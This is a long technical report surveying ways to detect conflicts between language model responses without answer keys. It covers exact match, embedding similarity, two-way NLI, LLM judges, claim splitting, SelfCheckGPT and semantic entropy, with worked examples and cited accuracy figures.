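# Detecting conflicts between language model responses without task-specific setups

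## What a conflict between two responses shows

A language model generates text in reply to a prompt, and some of that text is false. To measure how much, researchers usually ask the model questions and compare its responses with a list of correct answers. Conflict detection doesn't need this list. Someone collects two or more responses that bear on the same question and checks whether they can all be right. If they can't, at least one contains an error, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

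Users typically have no correct answer available when a model replies to them, as Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *UQLM*, a paper on a software package for detecting false model output. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) observe that many systems produce far too much text for people to review all of it, and they doubt that reviewing a random sample is enough when the stakes are high. Some tasks are beyond human checkers altogether. The best chess engines play better than any person, so no person can reliably grade their individual moves, and nobody can grade a forecast before the event. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) designed the tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for cases like these.

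### Response, conflict and disagreement

A response is the text a language model returns to one prompt. Two responses conflict, or contradict each other, when they cannot both be right. Disagreement is broader and covers any difference in what two responses assert or recommend, even when both may be acceptable.

If someone asks a model twice when a certain ship sank and gets "1911" and then "1912", the responses conflict. Two summaries of the same long report can differ without conflicting, since one may lead with the costs and the other with the timetable, and both may be good. Now suppose a model explains how to pick a lock in one response and declines to help in another. The refusal contains no claims about locks, so the two responses disagree only about whether to help, and the explanation may be accurate in every detail.

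The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) makes the same distinction between disagreement over whether a claim is true and disagreement over whether to perform an action. It adds that the second kind can be restated as a dispute over the claim "we should do it". An answer and a refusal would then conflict only if there is a right answer to whether the model should help, which a written usage policy might supply.

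"Cannot both be right" can be read strictly or loosely. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) starts from the strict standard used in logic, on which two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. It then adopts a looser standard, on which they contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count as a contradiction on the looser standard, although each could have sold the other a boat. This standard is closer to what readers mean by "contradiction", but under it a conflict between two responses makes an error very likely but not certain.

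Both texts must also be about the same thing. In an example from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic if they describe the same sinking, but not if they describe two. World knowledge sometimes settles whether two texts describe the same event. President Kennedy was assassinated only once, so, as de Marneffe and colleagues note, a text that puts the killing in Texas contradicts one that puts it in Washington. This is easier to judge for two responses to the same prompt than for two sentences from different newspapers, because the prompt usually fixes the event unless it is ambiguous.

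*Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives a working definition of contradiction within a single response, such as stating that an image contains six circles and then listing three on the left and four on the right. Two claims count as a contradiction only if they concern the same object or quantity, use the same conditions, time and measurement convention, and cannot both be true. The response must also not have withdrawn either claim or offered it only as an alternative. Most of this definition also applies to claims in two separate responses.

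Different numbers, for example, need not conflict. Zadrozny, Hematialam and Garbayo (2017), in *Towards Semantic Modeling of Contradictions and Disagreements*, studied medical guidelines, some of which recommend at least 150 minutes of exercise a week and others 150 to 300. A patient who exercises for 180 minutes satisfies both. But no patient can follow both a guideline for yearly breast screening and one for screening every two years. Their formal test takes the two recommended values, a₁ and a₂, and looks for their meet, written a₁ ∧ a₂, which is the value that satisfies both. For "20 minutes or more" and "30 minutes or more" the meet is "30 minutes or more". For "yearly" and "every two years" it is empty, and an empty meet makes the recommendations contradictory. (They keep the word "disagreement" for unequal values that do have a meet, a narrower use than the one here.)

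### From conflict to error

If a question has exactly one right answer and two responses give incompatible answers, at least one response is wrong. The conflict does not show which one.

When two responses conflict, both may be wrong. Logicians call two statements contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, and contradictories if exactly one must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) illustrates contraries with a dog that cannot be both black and white but may be neither. If the question is when a ship sank, "1911" and "1912" are contraries, since it may have sunk in 1913. "She is sitting" and "she is not sitting" are contradictories, so exactly one is wrong. Even two responses that seem to cover every possibility can both be false if the question rests on a false assumption. Aristotle's example was "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is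 well", which are both false if Socrates does not exist.

An example in the encyclopedia's article on disagreement shows how little we can learn about either party from a conflict between them. Janice and Danny are equally good at mathematics. When their homework answers differ, each is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the remaining 20%. Someone who knows only that their answers differ should therefore assign each answer a 60% chance of being wrong.

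Agreement between two responses does not prove that either is correct. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement to develop a logic for grading test-takers without an answer key. If two experts disagree anywhere on a test, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree everywhere, they could have any score from all right to all wrong. Over a whole test, counts of disagreement can also limit how accurate the group could be. Agreement can still be evidence. A person who learns that many well-informed people share a belief has some reason to hold it more firmly. This evidence is weak when the parties learned from the same sources and so tend to make the same mistakes.

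The assumption that a right answer exists can also be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares conflict-based alarms to smoke alarms, which signal trouble without locating the cause, and concedes that the cause may be the test itself. On MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and models pick the better of two chatbot replies, human experts agree with one another only about 80% of the time. Logic alone can't determine whether the disagreements come from mistakes by the experts or from comparisons that have no correct answer.

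### Three sources of responses

Responses worth comparing come from asking one model the same question repeatedly, asking several models the same question, or asking one model questions whose answers logically constrain one another.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly can reveal conflicts because the model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so its answers can differ. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. The paper's method is not meant to catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

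*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a confident error that goes undetected when the same question is repeated, while rewording the question or asking a second model produces a conflicting answer. Asked three times whether 3691 is a prime number, a model wrongly answered no each time, twice claiming that it was divisible by 7 and 13 and once by 7 and 19. The three answers agree on the main point, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The same model answered yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" and when asked whether the number's only factors are itself and one. A second model also answered yes to the original wording.

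A second model helps because it may not make the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, argue that a model's own uncertainty can't reveal a confident error, and that detecting one requires evidence from outside the model. In their method, the second model processes the first model's answer once, without generating any text, and its token probabilities show how unlikely the answer is under the second model. Comparing models can't reveal an error when they all give the same wrong answer.

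Rewording a question is the simplest case of asking logically related questions, since the answers must be the same. Other relations constrain the answers without making them equal. For example, a model that gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues state the general rule that if inputs x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P, their true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in some relation Q. A consistency check looks for inputs that satisfy P but on which the model's outputs violate Q. Each violation proves that the model is wrong on at least one of those inputs.

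### What "without task-specific setup" means

In this report, a comparison method is whatever decides whether two responses conflict. The crudest method checks whether the two strings match exactly. Natural language inference (NLI) is more flexible. It uses a model trained to classify a pair of texts as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction or neutral. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade responses. A detector combines a comparison method with a rule for when to raise a flag.

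Task-specific setup is anything people build by hand for one task, such as an answer key, a rubric, a fixed output format, an answer matcher or a tuned threshold. Methods differ in how much of it they need. Exact matching needs no answer key, but it suits only questions with one short answer. Bouchard and Chauhan note that it penalises harmless differences in phrasing, so in practice someone has to impose a format first. Corrada-Emmanuel's logic requires no knowledge of the subject, but it applies only if every answer falls under one of a fixed set of labels. Consistency checks need a rule, which is often specific to one domain. In chess, for example, a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped are equally good for the player to move. Once written, such a rule covers any number of positions.

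Bouchard and Chauhan describe their methods as "zero-resource", meaning that scoring a response requires no source documents, correct answers or internet access. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the detector flags a response whose score falls below a threshold. Someone still has to choose that threshold, which is easy to overlook. The UQLM package can also combine several scores into a weighted average. The default weights require nothing from the user, but to tune them, the user must supply prompts with ideal responses. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the tuned combination usually beat the individual scores.

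Farquhar and colleagues use a method that requires close to minimal setup and no data from the task at hand. It still requires extra samples and a way to compare meanings, and every other approach has its own requirements.

| What is compared | Extra responses | Second answering model | Token probabilities | Logical rule | NLI model or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Yes; Farquhar and colleagues mostly draw ten | No | Optional | No | Yes, unless exact matching will do |
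| Answers from several models | One from each added model | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless exact matching will do |
| One model's answer and a second model's probabilities for it, as in Gorbett and Jana | No | Yes, though it writes nothing | Yes, from the second model | No | No |
| One model's answers to related questions | One or more per related question | No | No | Yes | Only if the answers are free text |

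### False alarms and AUROC

A detector can raise a false alarm, flagging a correct answer, in two ways. First, the comparison method may report a conflict that doesn't exist. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to when a broadcaster launched its digital service, so it flagged a good answer. Second, the conflict may be real, but the flagged answer may be the correct one. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about US senators that a model first answered correctly, then answered wrongly several times when they sampled again with more randomness. A detector that scores the first answer by its agreement with the later ones will flag it even though it is correct.

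Researchers mostly compare detectors using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in three of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

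AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones. The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the threshold and on how common errors are. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones raises 108 flags, 99 of them on right answers. Computing an AUROC also requires knowing which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore test these detectors on benchmarks with answer keys, and anyone who uses a detector on a task without a key has to assume that its performance carries over.

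## Deciding whether two responses conflict

Suppose three responses give the population of the same town. The first reads "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010", the second is identical except that the number is 1,400, and the third reads "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200". A comparison method should report a conflict between the first and the second, but not between the first and the third. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) use these sentences in *MOLDCAST* to explain why software that searches for contradictions tends to return agreeing passages instead.

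### Exact match

Exact match checks whether two responses are identical strings, usually after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. It takes a few lines of code and almost no compute, and anyone can predict the result. But it reports a difference for both pairs of sentences, because it treats a change in wording the same way as a change in a number.

If the prompt asks for the number alone, the three responses become "1,200", "1,400" and "1,200", and exact match sorts them correctly.

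### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way. A detector built on this measure flags pairs whose cosine falls below a threshold. The model runs only once per response and the comparisons are quick arithmetic, so the method can handle very large collections. Unlike exact match, it can recognise a paraphrase.

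Measuring similarity fails on the town example because the conflict hardly changes the wording. The sentences with 1,200 and 1,400 share six of their eight distinct words, while the two sentences that agree share only four of ten. Banerjee and Usbeck note that the contradiction is at least as similar to the first sentence as the paraphrase is. Any threshold that accepts the paraphrase will therefore also accept the contradiction.

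The same thing happens with instructions, which people reverse by changing a word or two but restate by replacing most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The program flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness. The program's threshold of 0.60 was far too low, since all 56 rewrites scored above 0.83. But even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data, the program's average accuracy across changed and unchanged instructions did not exceed 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

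The problem is worse for longer sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a 44-word sentence about research grants and the same sentence with "not" added had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Cosine similarity does carry some information about conflict when the amount of rewording is held constant. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, and the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, though on only ten pairs of each kind per task. Similarly, Banerjee and Usbeck took pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit and paraphrased each sentence. About 99% of the paraphrases were closer to the sentence with the same fact than to the one with the changed fact. But two independent responses rarely come with such a matched comparison, so a cosine of 0.93 alone doesn't show whether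 they differ in style or in fact.

### NLI in both directions

An NLI model reads both texts together, one as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The program then swaps the texts and runs the model again. A sound model should return contradiction both times for 1,200 and 1,400, and entailment both times for the paraphrase.

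There are two reasons to compare two responses in both directions. First, contradiction is logically symmetric, but *ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a test of conflict detectors, found that the output of most models depends on the order of the texts. Second, entailment often does hold in only one direction. "The town had 1,200 residents and 200 dogs" entails "The town had 1,200 residents", but the shorter sentence is neutral towards the longer one. One-way entailment suggests that one response omits something the other includes. Two-way entailment means that the responses are equivalent, and Farquhar and colleagues use it to group repeated answers when they compute semantic entropy.

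The program can turn the probabilities into a verdict with either of two rules, neither of which needs a tuned threshold. Under the strict rule, it reports a conflict only if contradiction is the most probable of the three labels. Under the looser rule, contradiction only has to be more probable than entailment. Cheng and colleagues tried both rules on single sentences and measured precision (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall (the share of real conflicts that are reported). With the larger of their two NLI models, the strict rule gave 97% precision and 72% recall, and the looser rule gave 86% precision and 92% recall.

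NLI models are much smaller than chat models, so each run takes little compute. Their main weakness is long text, possibly because most of them were trained on single sentences. Under the looser rule, the smaller NLI model detected 82% of the conflicts between sentences but only 55% of those between paragraphs.

NLI models tend to label pairs of long answers neutral. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) used an NLI model to compare answers from several language models with human answers. The NLI model labelled 86–90% of the pairs neutral and fewer than 7% contradictory. The paper concludes that direct factual conflicts are relatively rare, but the low rate may be partly due to the method. Two free-form answers usually contain different details, so a pair can be labelled neutral even if one detail conflicts.

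### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the question and both responses, with instructions to explain whether the responses contradict each other and then answer yes or no. It needs no special training, and it can use the question to work out what the responses refer to. In the town example, it should answer yes for 1,400 and no for the paraphrase. A person can also check its explanation.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used judges to find places where a model contradicts itself. They asked a model to describe a person or thing, then had it write each sentence of the description again from the same preceding text. To keep both versions on the same subject, the prompt gave the beginning of a fact and left the end blank, as in "He; was born; _". The method compares alternative versions of the same sentence, not different sentences of the finished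 text.

ChatGPT said the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born in 1955 in one version and in 1960 in the other. The judge, also ChatGPT, reported a contradiction. Freeman was born in 1957, so both versions were wrong. Both versions were wrong in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

Mündler and colleagues had people label the sentence pairs from 360 descriptions by four models. Depending on the model, between 16% and 23% of sentences had a contradictory second version. When judging ChatGPT's sentences, GPT-4 had 91% precision and 82% recall, and ChatGPT had 84% and 83%. Two weaker open models, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, were also precise (95% and 90%) but found only 46% and 25% of the contradictions. Checking a description used 79 times as many tokens as writing it and cost about four cents.

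Newer judges can be much better at recognising contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested ten models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the relative positions of objects. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of the sets, while o4-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering, recognised it in 99%. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons in steps but recognised it in only 58%.

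### Splitting long responses into claims

Two long responses may agree on most points and conflict on one. To find the conflict, a language model first breaks each response into single factual claims, and an NLI model or judge then compares the claims. Splitting doesn't change the town sentences, which are already single claims, but it helps when the population figure is in the middle of a page of local history. It also shows where the responses conflict.

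Checking every claim in one response against every claim in another takes 400 comparisons if each response has 20 claims. *IUQ* (2026) instead shows a model a set of answers and a set of claims together and asks what percentage is contradictory. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) has a judge compare each part of one response with the whole of another. Both methods give the judge more text at once, and Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConflictScore* that models often merge or overlook contradictory details in long inputs.

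Splitting can also produce false alarms by separating a claim from its qualification. "Everyone should get the vaccine except people with certain allergies" might become "everyone should get the vaccine", which conflicts with a response that advises some allergic people against it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores can depend on whether the splitter keeps such a sentence whole.

The table shows each method's expected result on the town sentences and the work needed to compare ten responses with one another (45 pairs).

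| Method | 1,200 and 1,400 | 1,200 and its paraphrase | Work for ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Different | 45 string comparisons |
| Embedding similarity | Similar | Similar | 10 model runs, then 45 cosines |
| Two-way NLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 90 runs of a small model |
| LLM judge | Conflict | No conflict | 45 calls to a large model, or 90 to try both orders |
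| Claim splitting | As for the NLI model or judge | As for the NLI model or judge | With 20 claims per response, 10 calls to split, then 18,000 claim pairs or 900 comparisons of a claim with a whole response |

### How accurately the methods recognise conflicts

Researchers have tested these methods more often on conflicts between documents than between model responses. Many chatbots answer from documents that a search engine retrieves, and those documents may contradict one another.

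Cheng and colleagues started from questions with known answers. They had Llama 3 70B invent alternative answers and write a short text supporting each one. Two texts that supported different answers counted as a conflict. Three annotators checked 200 pairs, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 92% of them. The researchers tested NLI models, LLM judges, and factual-consistency models, which score whether one text supports everything in another.

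| Method | Sentences: precision / recall (%) | Paragraphs: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger NLI model, looser rule | 86.0 / 91.9 | 93.1 / 88.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.8 / 65.6 | 93.9 / 71.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.2 / 73.4 | 98.3 / 74.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99.1 / 22.9 | 99.5 / 22.5 |
| AlignScore-large (factual consistency) | 81.6 / 76.8 | 72.2 / 92.0 |

The general-purpose models of 2024 rarely reported a conflict that wasn't there, but they missed many real ones. AlignScore raised more false alarms, perhaps because an unsupported detail lowers its score even if nothing contradicts it.

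Cheng and colleagues also edited texts to support a different answer while keeping their other details, much like changing 1,200 to 1,400. GPT-4 recognised 80% of these conflicts, against 69% of those between independently written texts. Near-identical wording makes conflicts hard to detect with embeddings, but it made them easier for GPT-4 to detect, probably because the texts had fewer other differences. When two texts of four facts each conflicted on only one fact, GPT-4 noticed 71% of the time, compared with 98% when they conflicted on two.

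Artificial conflicts may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Banerjee and Usbeck found that, on three standard benchmarks, their search method kept 79–95% of its advantage over cosine similarity when its learned part no longer received the query. GPT-4 had written the contradictions in two of these benchmarks, and their style made them recognisable. The search method had been trained on similar examples. Cheng and colleagues used their detectors without such training, so the detectors had less opportunity to learn to rely on style.

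*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested models on whole sets of documents, because checking 20 documents in pairs would take 190 comparisons. When told to think step by step, Claude 3 Sonnet had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 57%, up from 30% without the instruction. The same instruction cut the recall of Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 20%, so a prompt that helps one judge may harm another. Without the instruction, Llama found 89% of conflicts between two documents but only 33% of those within a single document.

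People miss conflicts too. Two expert annotators marked 84 of 100 artificial contradictions within one document or between two, and Gokul and colleagues found on inspection that the other 16 were also real. So it helps if a detector points to the conflicting sentences. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both what share of the conflicting sentences a model lists and what share of the listed sentences conflict. Without the second measure, a model could get a perfect score by listing the entire document.

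Liu and colleagues report better results with newer models. Their ConflictScore measures whether a response ignores disagreement among its sources. It splits the response into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One version of the score is the share of conflicted claims. The other calculates the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, then averages this over all claims. For example, a claim with three supporting documents and one contradicting document has a value of 0.25.

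To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents from five datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling.

| Dataset | Origin of the conflicts | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Altered passages | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| MacNoise-NQ | Altered passages | 95.4 | 88.3 |
| MacNoise-TQA | Altered passages | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| AmbigDocs | Different things with the same name | 100.0 | 84.2 |
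| ConflictingQA | Web pages on contested questions | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| All five | | 98.0 | 90.1 |

These precision figures are probably too high for comparing responses. In every dataset except ConflictingQA, the examples without a conflict consist of one supporting document and two random documents about something else. Two responses to the same prompt are nearly always about the same thing, which makes it harder to rule out a conflict. ConflictingQA is closer to this situation. Gemini correctly found no conflict in 84% of its conflict-free examples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 71%. The recall figures may be too low, because Liu and colleagues attributed 28 of the 50 errors they inspected to incorrect labels in the datasets. The test also supplied ready-made claims, so it didn't measure mistakes in splitting text into claims.

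Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, used naturally occurring conflicts from fact-checking datasets and had people label which answers to a question conflict. For example, 0.45°C and 0.8°C are conflicting answers to how much warming greenhouse gases cause. Dogs, cats and ferrets are compatible answers to which pets can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled to tell conflicting answers from compatible ones. But they had to do this while writing an answer from several long passages, so some of their errors may have come from the writing.

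Mündler and colleagues' test is closer to comparing responses, since a model wrote both sentences in each pair, but its judges date from 2023. The document tests suggest current judges would miss fewer conflicts, but don't show how many fewer.

### Omissions, hedges, dates and refusals

If one response gives the population and another leaves it out, the two don't conflict, but a judge that can answer only yes or no may treat the omission as a contradiction. The prompt in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection* therefore allows three answers: "no" for a direct factual contradiction, "neutral" if the other response contains too little related content, and "yes" otherwise.

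Hedged claims are harder to compare because "about 1,200" and "1,250" can both be right. Banerjee and Usbeck trained their method to recognise contradictions, but it learned to match the form of numbers and ignores their size. It treats "about 1,200" and "1,250" as no more compatible than "1,200" and "9,000". Weakened instructions cause the opposite mistake. When Frias changed "must" to "should", the embedding program usually scored the result as more similar to the original than a faithful rewording. A judge can follow a rule for how much difference "about" allows, but someone has to write the rule, and a margin that suits populations may not suit drug doses.

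Differences in date or scope can make correct responses look contradictory. Liu and colleagues mention sources that give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because the figures are from different years. The definition of conflict in *Beyond Correctness* excludes such cases by requiring the same time and measurement convention. A judge can apply this definition only if it has the dates, so a program that splits responses into claims should copy the date into every claim.

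Sometimes the question is ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues found that ambiguity was the main reason for wrong labels in their data. "Who was the president of the United States?" has many correct answers unless the question gives a date. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the University of Phoenix is the biggest American university if online students count, and the University of Central Florida is one of those that rank first if they don't. If each response states which students it counts, a judge can see that both may be right. If neither does, the judge will probably report a conflict, and the remedy is to clarify the question.

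Other conflicts between two texts appear only when a third is taken into account. In one of Gokul and colleagues' examples, the Smiths spend their winter holidays in the tropics according to one text, and ski every winter according to another. These conflict because, according to a third text, the Smiths take only one holiday a year, always in winter. Annotators recognised only 17 of 40 conflicts of this kind.

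Refusals need their own label, because counting them as contradictions inflates the number of errors and counting them as agreement hides that the model didn't answer.

### How the scale changes the count

The number of conflicts also depends on the available categories. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) had five systems, two of them versions of the same model, label 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the fact-checking company Lenz. The possible labels were "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False", and a program compared the systems' labels by exact match. At least one label differed from the others on 67% of the claims. Two labels were at least two categories apart on 34%, and on 21%, one system labeled the claim "True" and another labeled it "False".

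If the scale had only two categories, with "True" and "Mostly True" in one and "Misleading" and "False" in the other, every gap of two or more of the original categories would still count as a split, and so would a gap between "Mostly True" and "Misleading". The share of split claims would therefore lie between 34% and 67%.

Jordanov concludes that at least one label must be wrong on the 67%. This conclusion assumes sharp boundaries between the categories. "True" and "Mostly True" may both be defensible for the same claim, in which case the systems' labels differ but don't conflict. Human fact-checkers don't fully agree on such labels either. Their agreement on AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 claims, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

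The systems also could not abstain. In early trials, some models often declined to judge the harder claims, so some of the final labels may be little more than guesses. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable fact-checkers, but it has published the labels, so others can recount them with different categories.

The models also used the scale differently. Gemini 3 Pro put 6% of the claims in the two middle categories, while Claude Opus 4.7 put 45% there. So some of the splits may reflect a preference for firm or qualified labels, even where the two models would have given the same facts in a longer answer.

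## Comparing repeated answers from one model

The simplest way to get responses to compare is to ask one model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation. Disagreement among the answers is a warning that the model may be guessing, because guesses tend to change between runs, while an answer that appears often in the training data tends to recur.

### Voting on the final answer

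Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, repeated questions to get better answers, not to detect errors. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. One problem asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM 540B answered 40 when it always chose the most likely next token, but two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, taking the most common answer raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

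Wang and colleagues also found that the share of solutions agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so low agreement can be a sign that the answer is wrong. But counting votes requires final answers that a program can match exactly, and the rule for extracting them differed by task. For arithmetic, the program took the first number after "The answer is". Wang and colleagues suggested that the method could extend to free text if someone found a good way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

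### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tried several ways of doing this. Their program generates the response it is going to check with no randomness, then samples 20 more responses to the same prompt. It compares each sentence of the first response with each sample and records a value from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent). The sentence's score is the average of these values over the N samples:

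S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

One version prompts an LLM to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. Suppose the sentence gives a birth date, and the LLM replies "yes" for four samples, "no" for 15 and something else for one. The score is 15.5/20, or 0.775.

Another version uses an NLI model. It ignores the neutral label and calculates the probability of contradiction from the model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment, z_c and z_e:

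P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e)).

Omissions can distort both versions. The judge can give a high score to a true but rarely mentioned detail, and the NLI version allows only contradiction or entailment, even when neither fits.

The other three versions don't look for contradictions directly. One uses BERTScore, which measures how similar sentences are using embeddings of their words. Another generates multiple-choice questions about the response and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The simplest finds the word in the sentence that appears least often across all the responses.

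To test them, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 73% for detecting false sentences and 27% for detecting true ones, the same as each category's share of the sentences.

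| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best of four measures in each column) | 87.5 | 54.0 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
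| LLM judge (ChatGPT) | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The judge and the NLI model did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The samples were a surprisingly good substitute for a reference text. When Manakul and colleagues replaced them with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, the judge's score for finding false sentences barely changed (93.6), although its correlation with the human scores rose to 0.86. But the passages came from an old model that got most of its sentences wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods would find a rare error in a mostly accurate text.

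### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores one response against the others. Semantic entropy measures how widely all the answers to a question scatter. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. The program takes them one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group, with the question included for context. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts another.
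3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

The formula for the last step is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model reveals its token probabilities, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Otherwise, it uses the share of answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version performs about as well, so the method also works with models that return only text.

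Suppose that ten answers to when a ship sank fall into a group of six ("1912"), a group of three ("1911") and a group of one ("1913"). The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

the nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

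Grouping answers by meaning stops rewording from raising the entropy. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each wording counts separately, but 0.33 if the first two are grouped together.

The entropy is calculated once for the whole question, so in the ship example, users who received "1912" and "1913" would see the same warning, 0.90. SelfCheckGPT would normally give "1913" the higher score because fewer samples agree with it.

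Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. The AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the method's performance on TriviaQA came from grouping the answers by meaning. On CoQA, the count alone gave only 0.66.

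Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. For the reading-comprehension questions, they left out the passages containing the answers, because otherwise the models made too few errors to study.

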